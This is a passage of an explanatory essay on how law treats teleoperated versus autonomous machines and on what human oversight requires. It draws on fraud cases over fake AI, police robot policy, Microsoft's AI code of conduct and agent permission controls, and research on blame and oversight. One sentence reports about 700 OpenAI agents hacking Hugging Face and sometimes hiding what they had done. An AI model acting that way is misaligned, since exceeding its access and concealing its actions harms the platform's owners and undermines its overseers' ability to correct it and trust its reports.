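The SEC said it had considered Presto's finances and cooperation. It needed to show only negligence for Presto's main violation, whereas Saniger is charged with deliberate fraud, and each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) says he raised more than $42 million and asks the court to bar him from running public companies. Bloomberg Tax's *App CEO Lured $42 Million From Investors With Bogus AI, SEC Says* (2025) reports that the SEC alleges in that lawsuit that contract workers placed almost all of Nate's orders during its early fundraising in 2019 and 2020.

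Intervention rates can also overstate how much software needs human help. Presto's later chief executive argued that its workers stepped in too often, which kept the software from learning from difficult orders, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*. If he was right, the 70% figure partly reflected the workers' caution. A useful disclosure would separate the orders that workers entered from those the software would have got wrong.

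Saniger allegedly told employees that Nate's automation rate was a trade secret. Several robotaxi companies give the same reason for withholding their intervention figures. This secrecy means outsiders have to trust a company's description of its own automation, though it isn't evidence of fraud.

Both cases protect investors, but Nate's customers had a different interest at stake. They gave the app their billing and shipping details, and if the allegations are true, strangers in a call centre used those details to place their orders. Some customers wouldn't have minded if they had known, but others would have typed in the details themselves.

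Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It does not require anyone to disclose that a person is behind something that looks like AI. EU consumer law forbids misleading claims, but it can be enforced only after someone discovers the deception. The Robot Report argues that 1X must be upfront about when NEO is under remote control. A light on the robot's head that turns on whenever a person can see through its cameras would inform guests as well as the owner.

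### Permission and the power to stop

Software agents carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files, and companies usually describe human oversight of them in terms of permission. A person has supervisory control of the agent, which means they give it a task and access to certain systems and can stop it, but do not direct each click.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Its overriding aim is for people to keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The models must not try to evade human oversight. They must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure even if they finish the task (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). The draft also sets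 out a chain of command (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command*). Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight.

Microsoft had not begun training models on the code when it published the draft. It opened a six-week consultation and planned to release a revised version by the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027. Until then the code only states what Microsoft intends, and afterwards its value will depend on how well the training works. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave a reason for doubt when he cited the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

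A stop command that works only if the model follows it is weaker than one that cuts off the model's access. *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains controls of the second kind, which Microsoft described in October. A company can narrow an agent's permissions during a task, for example by letting it still read data but not change any. The agent can then finish the harmless part of its work, much as a ship in a "degraded state" may continue its voyage within its limits.

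An agent's speed can make its supervisor respond too late, as signal delay can for a remote driver. An agent that changes ten records a second will change 600 while its supervisor spends a minute reading the alert. Permissions set beforehand limit that damage, while the stop button limits only the damage that would occur after someone presses it. Asking a person to approve all 600 changes would probably work no better than the officer's two-minute approval of 80 vehicles.

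An agent's list of permissions should also name the people who can use its access. A customer who gives an agent access to her email needs to know whether the company's staff can also read it. If the charges against Saniger are true, Nate's customers were authorising a call centre when they thought they were authorising a program.

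## Arguments over whether the distinction should matter in law

Nate's customers allegedly mistook people for software. In 2022, critics of San Francisco's police robots made something like the opposite mistake when they warned about "killer robots" and the automation of policing, even though police officers would have controlled the robots the whole time. The critics still won a ban, and there are good reasons for it that don't depend on the robots being autonomous.

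### One rule for armed robots

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let the police use robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. A trained officer would steer a robot carrying an explosive charge towards a violent or armed person. Only the police chief or one of two other senior officers could authorise this, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department had no plans to put guns on its robots.

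A week later, after a fierce public reaction, the supervisors reversed themselves and voted unanimously to ban such use (Associated Press, *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots*, 2022). The ban was provisional, and they sent the question back to a committee.

The San Francisco police department's posted *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026) records that all 11 supervisors voted in June 2026 to let the police keep using their equipment. The police had 17 ground robots. In 2025, apart from training, they used only small throwable ones, and did so seven times.

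The prohibition appears under the heading "unmanned, remotely piloted" ground vehicles, so it arguably doesn't cover an armed robot that drives itself. But California also requires local approval for "weaponized" vehicles "of any kind", so the police couldn't buy such a robot without the supervisors' approval.

Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers avoided this gap in a pledge they published in October 2022. Silicon Republic's *Boston Dynamics and others condemn weaponising general robots* names the others as Agility, Anybotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies promise not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They object to weapons on robots that are "remotely or autonomously operated", widely available and able to reach places where people live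 and work.

Those dangers don't depend on whether a person or software controls the robot. A stalker could do as much harm with an armed robot he steers by video as with one that finds its own target, and he would need less software. An inspector can also see a weapon easily, whereas a software update can make a remotely controlled robot autonomous overnight.

A robot with an explosive might end a mass shooting without risking an officer's life, but San Francisco's ban on both teleoperated and autonomous weapons rules out that option. A law that banned only autonomous weapons would have allowed it. The supervisors' choice is still defensible, because an explosive can injure people whom the operator can't see on camera. The robot makers took a position that is less restrictive for police. In their letter, they don't object to "existing technologies" that governments use to uphold their laws,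 which may well include a police bomb robot.

Most uncrewed machines carry no weapon, and few people want to ban them. The legal questions are then who may operate them and who is responsible for the harm they cause, and putting teleoperated and autonomous machines in a single category does little to answer those questions.

### The case for a firm line

When a person controls a machine, the law has someone to license, question and punish. For example, it can take away a remote driver's licence if she drives drunk. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A remote driver has all four if she has a clear picture and the robot is moving at walking pace.

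*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person whose contribution the process needs from a person who can change the result but isn't needed for it. It compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A Patriot operator is a gate in semi-automatic mode and a switch in automatic mode.

A regulator could test whether a person is a gate by removing them and seeing whether the machine still acts. The result would be easier to verify than a company's account of its workers' role. But someone can be a gate and still contribute nothing, like the officer who approved 80 targets in two minutes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux's distinction, treats routine approval as no oversight at all.

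### When the operator takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can absorb blame in the same way, protecting the reputation of a technology they only partly control.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people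 on board.

The pilots had direct control and made the fatal mistake, so under a firm distinction between teleoperation and autonomy they were responsible. American news reports concentrated on them. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated aircraft, where they got little practice flying by hand. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but they don't certify how well the pilot and autopilot work together.

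Her other main example from transport is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's system was running. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who had been looking down and may have been watching a television programme, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

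Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and she picked accidents in which operators got the blame. Her cases therefore show that this can happen, but not how often. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and newspapers blamed the computer. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

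*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises British and EU law on similar grounds. It argues that systems that combine people and machines often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" when assigning responsibility.

Supporters of a firm legal distinction can reply that the remedy is a fairer rule on blame. The Law Commission's proposed defence would protect a careful remote driver from punishment for a bad signal, while a driver who watched television would still be guilty. The defence deals well with blame but does less to prevent accidents, because it doesn't oblige anyone to fix the operator's screen.

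### Does it help to require a human?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) makes a broader objection. He examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents on how governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, others require human discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human oversight. He argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

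An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often use it badly. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction by frequently overriding advice to release defendants before trial. Explaining how the software works may not help either, because experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

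Green thinks these policies do harm, because they make faulty systems seem safe to adopt and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work.

One of three good replies to Green is that his evidence does not cover remote driving. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. That definition fits a remote assistant or a supervisor, but not a remote driver, who has no prediction to review. His findings are therefore a reason to doubt supervision, and they arguably strengthen the case for distinguishing it from teleoperation.

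Another reply is that a poor reviewer may still be better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is a terrible rate. But thousands of people might have avoided a false accusation if someone had looked at their files. Green himself doesn't want algorithms to run without people. He also accepts that better design may help, such as making reviewers reach their own decision before they see the machine's.

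Green complained that lawmakers had not defined what good oversight requires, and researchers have also begun to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work: an overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the intention to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it makes harms rarer and less severe. A regulator could use both definitions, but they don't establish that a tired worker overseeing twenty robots can meet them.

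Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, produce evidence that its human overseers can do their job, and win public approval before using it. San Francisco's procedure for police equipment is a partial example, since the police need the supervisors' consent and must hold public meetings. The procedure worked in 2022, when the robots were in the news. But public approval can also become routine. In February 2026, the San Francisco Police Department held two community meetings on its annual equipment report and received no public feedback at either.

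### Nine reasons to have a person there

Lawmakers often add a person to an automated system because people are good at some things and machines at others. Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that combining the two gives the strengths of both, when it can just as easily combine a slow human with an inflexible machine. The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

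They identify nine roles that a law might want the person to fill. The examples here involve someone who works remotely with delivery robots.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | Tells a robot that the "person" blocking its path is a statue |
| Resilience | Steers the robot home when its software fails |
| Justification | Explains to a customer why the robot turned back |
| Dignity | Hears the side of someone whom the robot has reported for theft |
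| Accountability | Answers to the police after a collision |
| Stand-in | Sits at a screen so that the company can say it has human oversight |
| Friction | Approves each road crossing, which slows the fleet down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software could do |
| Interface | Helps a customer who can't open the lid |

Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects mistakes must be able to change what the robot does, while someone who explains its decisions only has to understand them. A person whose only role is to take the blame needs no powers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds a similar mix of roles in the history of the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation the person prevents accidents, in weapons policy the person authorises an attack, and in machine learning the person supplies training data. The employee who folds laundry through a NEO robot is doing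 housework and also supplying training data.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play and then regulate the whole system, including its screens, training and management. They recognise that companies are unlikely to admit employing someone to absorb blame, and suggest fines or a presumption of bad faith for companies that misdescribe the role.

### Rules about functions and rules about results

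American railway regulation is one of their models. Designers of automatic train-stopping systems must allow for an operator's limited memory and attention. They must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and explain what the automation has done and why. They must also write down their assumptions about human performance so that inspectors can compare them with what happened.

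A functional law for uncrewed machines would attach duties like these to particular tasks:

- **Target selection:** for an armed machine, a named person examines each target, which is stricter than the Pentagon's test of whether an operator selected it.
- **Response time:** anyone whom the company relies on to prevent an accident has long enough to do so, including signal delay.
- **Information:** that person can see whatever they need for the decision.
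- **Fallback:** the machine reaches a safe state if the person or the link fails.
- **Workload:** nobody has more machines, or longer shifts, than they can manage.

This approach suits machines in which one person has several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only if a person confirms, picks its own route unless the person objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, though the person might be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. One label for the whole car would be wrong about at least some of these functions.

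The main drawback of distinguishing teleoperation from autonomy in law is complexity. The American nuclear regulator's guidelines on control-room displays and other interfaces run to 563 pages. Crootof and colleagues note that their examples come from industries where failures kill people and expert agencies regulate heavily. Such regulation may be too expensive elsewhere. Inspectors would need records of delays, camera images and staffing, and would have to understand software that companies prefer to keep secret. Lawmakers would also have to set limits with little evidence, as Germany did when it chose a limit of 0.2 seconds.

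An outcome-based law avoids most of this. It sets a standard such as a maximum injury rate, applies it to every mode, and lets companies decide how to meet it, for example with remote drivers, better software or both.

Collecting enough data is difficult. Suppose the law allows one serious injury per million kilometres. A company would need about three million kilometres without a serious injury to be 95% confident that its true rate was below the limit. A hundred pavement robots that each cover 60 kilometres a day would take 500 days. If remote drivers steered for only 2% of that distance, collecting the same evidence for remote driving alone would take about 68 years. Regulators could combine the data from both modes, but they could then fail to notice that one was dangerous if the other was safe. They also couldn't tell from a good record on ordinary days what would happen in a power cut.

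### One delivery robot, three switches

Suppose a robot is carrying groceries along the pavement at 6 km/h, driven by its own software. Roadworks block the way, so a remote driver takes over and steers it along the edge of the road. Once it is back on the pavement, she returns control to the software but watches it cross the next street, ready to press stop. After the crossing she turns to another robot, and the software completes the trip alone.

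Under a single rule, the company is responsible for the whole trip from the shop to the customer's door. The same insurance, speed limit and fallback requirements apply throughout, and an injured person doesn't have to find out whether a remote driver or the software was driving. But the rule can't set standards for the remote driver's eyesight or working hours without treating teleoperation differently from autonomy.

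The table compares the two approaches whose requirements change during the trip.

| Part of the trip | Firm line | Functional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software drives, nobody watches | The company answers for the robot | The robot detects people and stops safely if it fails |
| She steers past the roadworks | She is the driver and needs a licence | Limits on delay and speed; a clear view of traffic; one robot at a time |
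| She watches the crossing | Depends on the definition | Enough time to notice a hazard and stop the robot; no other robots to watch |
| Software drives, nobody watches | The company answers for the robot | The same as at the start |

Which side of a firm line the crossing falls on depends on how the line is defined. By Baum and Laux's test, the woman watching is a switch and the software is in control, because the robot would cross without her. Under a test like Britain's, her watching would be enough to make the trip non-autonomous at that point.

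Now suppose the robot hits a cyclist on the crossing. Its camera first captured him one second before the collision. The signal delay was 0.3 seconds and the operator needed about a second to react, so even a perfectly attentive person would have pressed stop too late. A firm line that made her the driver would place responsibility on her, although she could not have prevented the crash. Functional duties would place it on the company, which relied on her to do something nobody could do. The company could have sent the robot across more slowly, chosen a crossing with a better view, or given the robot better sensors.

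If the collision had happened at the handover, an investigator would first have to establish who had control. People can badly misjudge this. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors, after its crew transferred steering from one station to another without realising it. The notice on the display was too small to catch their attention. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. A firm line between teleoperation and autonomy therefore needs a display that makes the current mode obvious and a record of every switch, both of which a functional law could require.

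Under an outcome standard, the collision adds one injury to the company's total. If the total stays below the limit, the company faces no penalty, though the cyclist may still have a claim for compensation. If the total rises above the limit, the company has a strong reason to find the cause, even if no regulator thought of it.

A company will prefer whichever description of its remote worker costs it least. If the law draws a firm line between teleoperation and autonomy, the company might call her an observer to avoid paying for a licence, then call her the driver after a crash. A law that classified her by what she does would limit this, but the company could still claim that she was only checking video quality and that it never relied on her to stop the robot. If one rule covered both teleoperation and autonomy, the company would gain nothing by changing her description.

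An outcome standard gives no mode an advantage if it counts every injury in every mode. If it counts only injuries that are the robot's fault, the company has a reason to blame an injured cyclist. Google published accident records for its self-driving test cars between 2015 and 2017 and attributed almost all of the crashes to human drivers. Elish noticed a surprising number of rear-end collisions among them. The cars may have been driving so cautiously that drivers behind them misjudged what the cars would do, and a record of legal fault would not have shown this.
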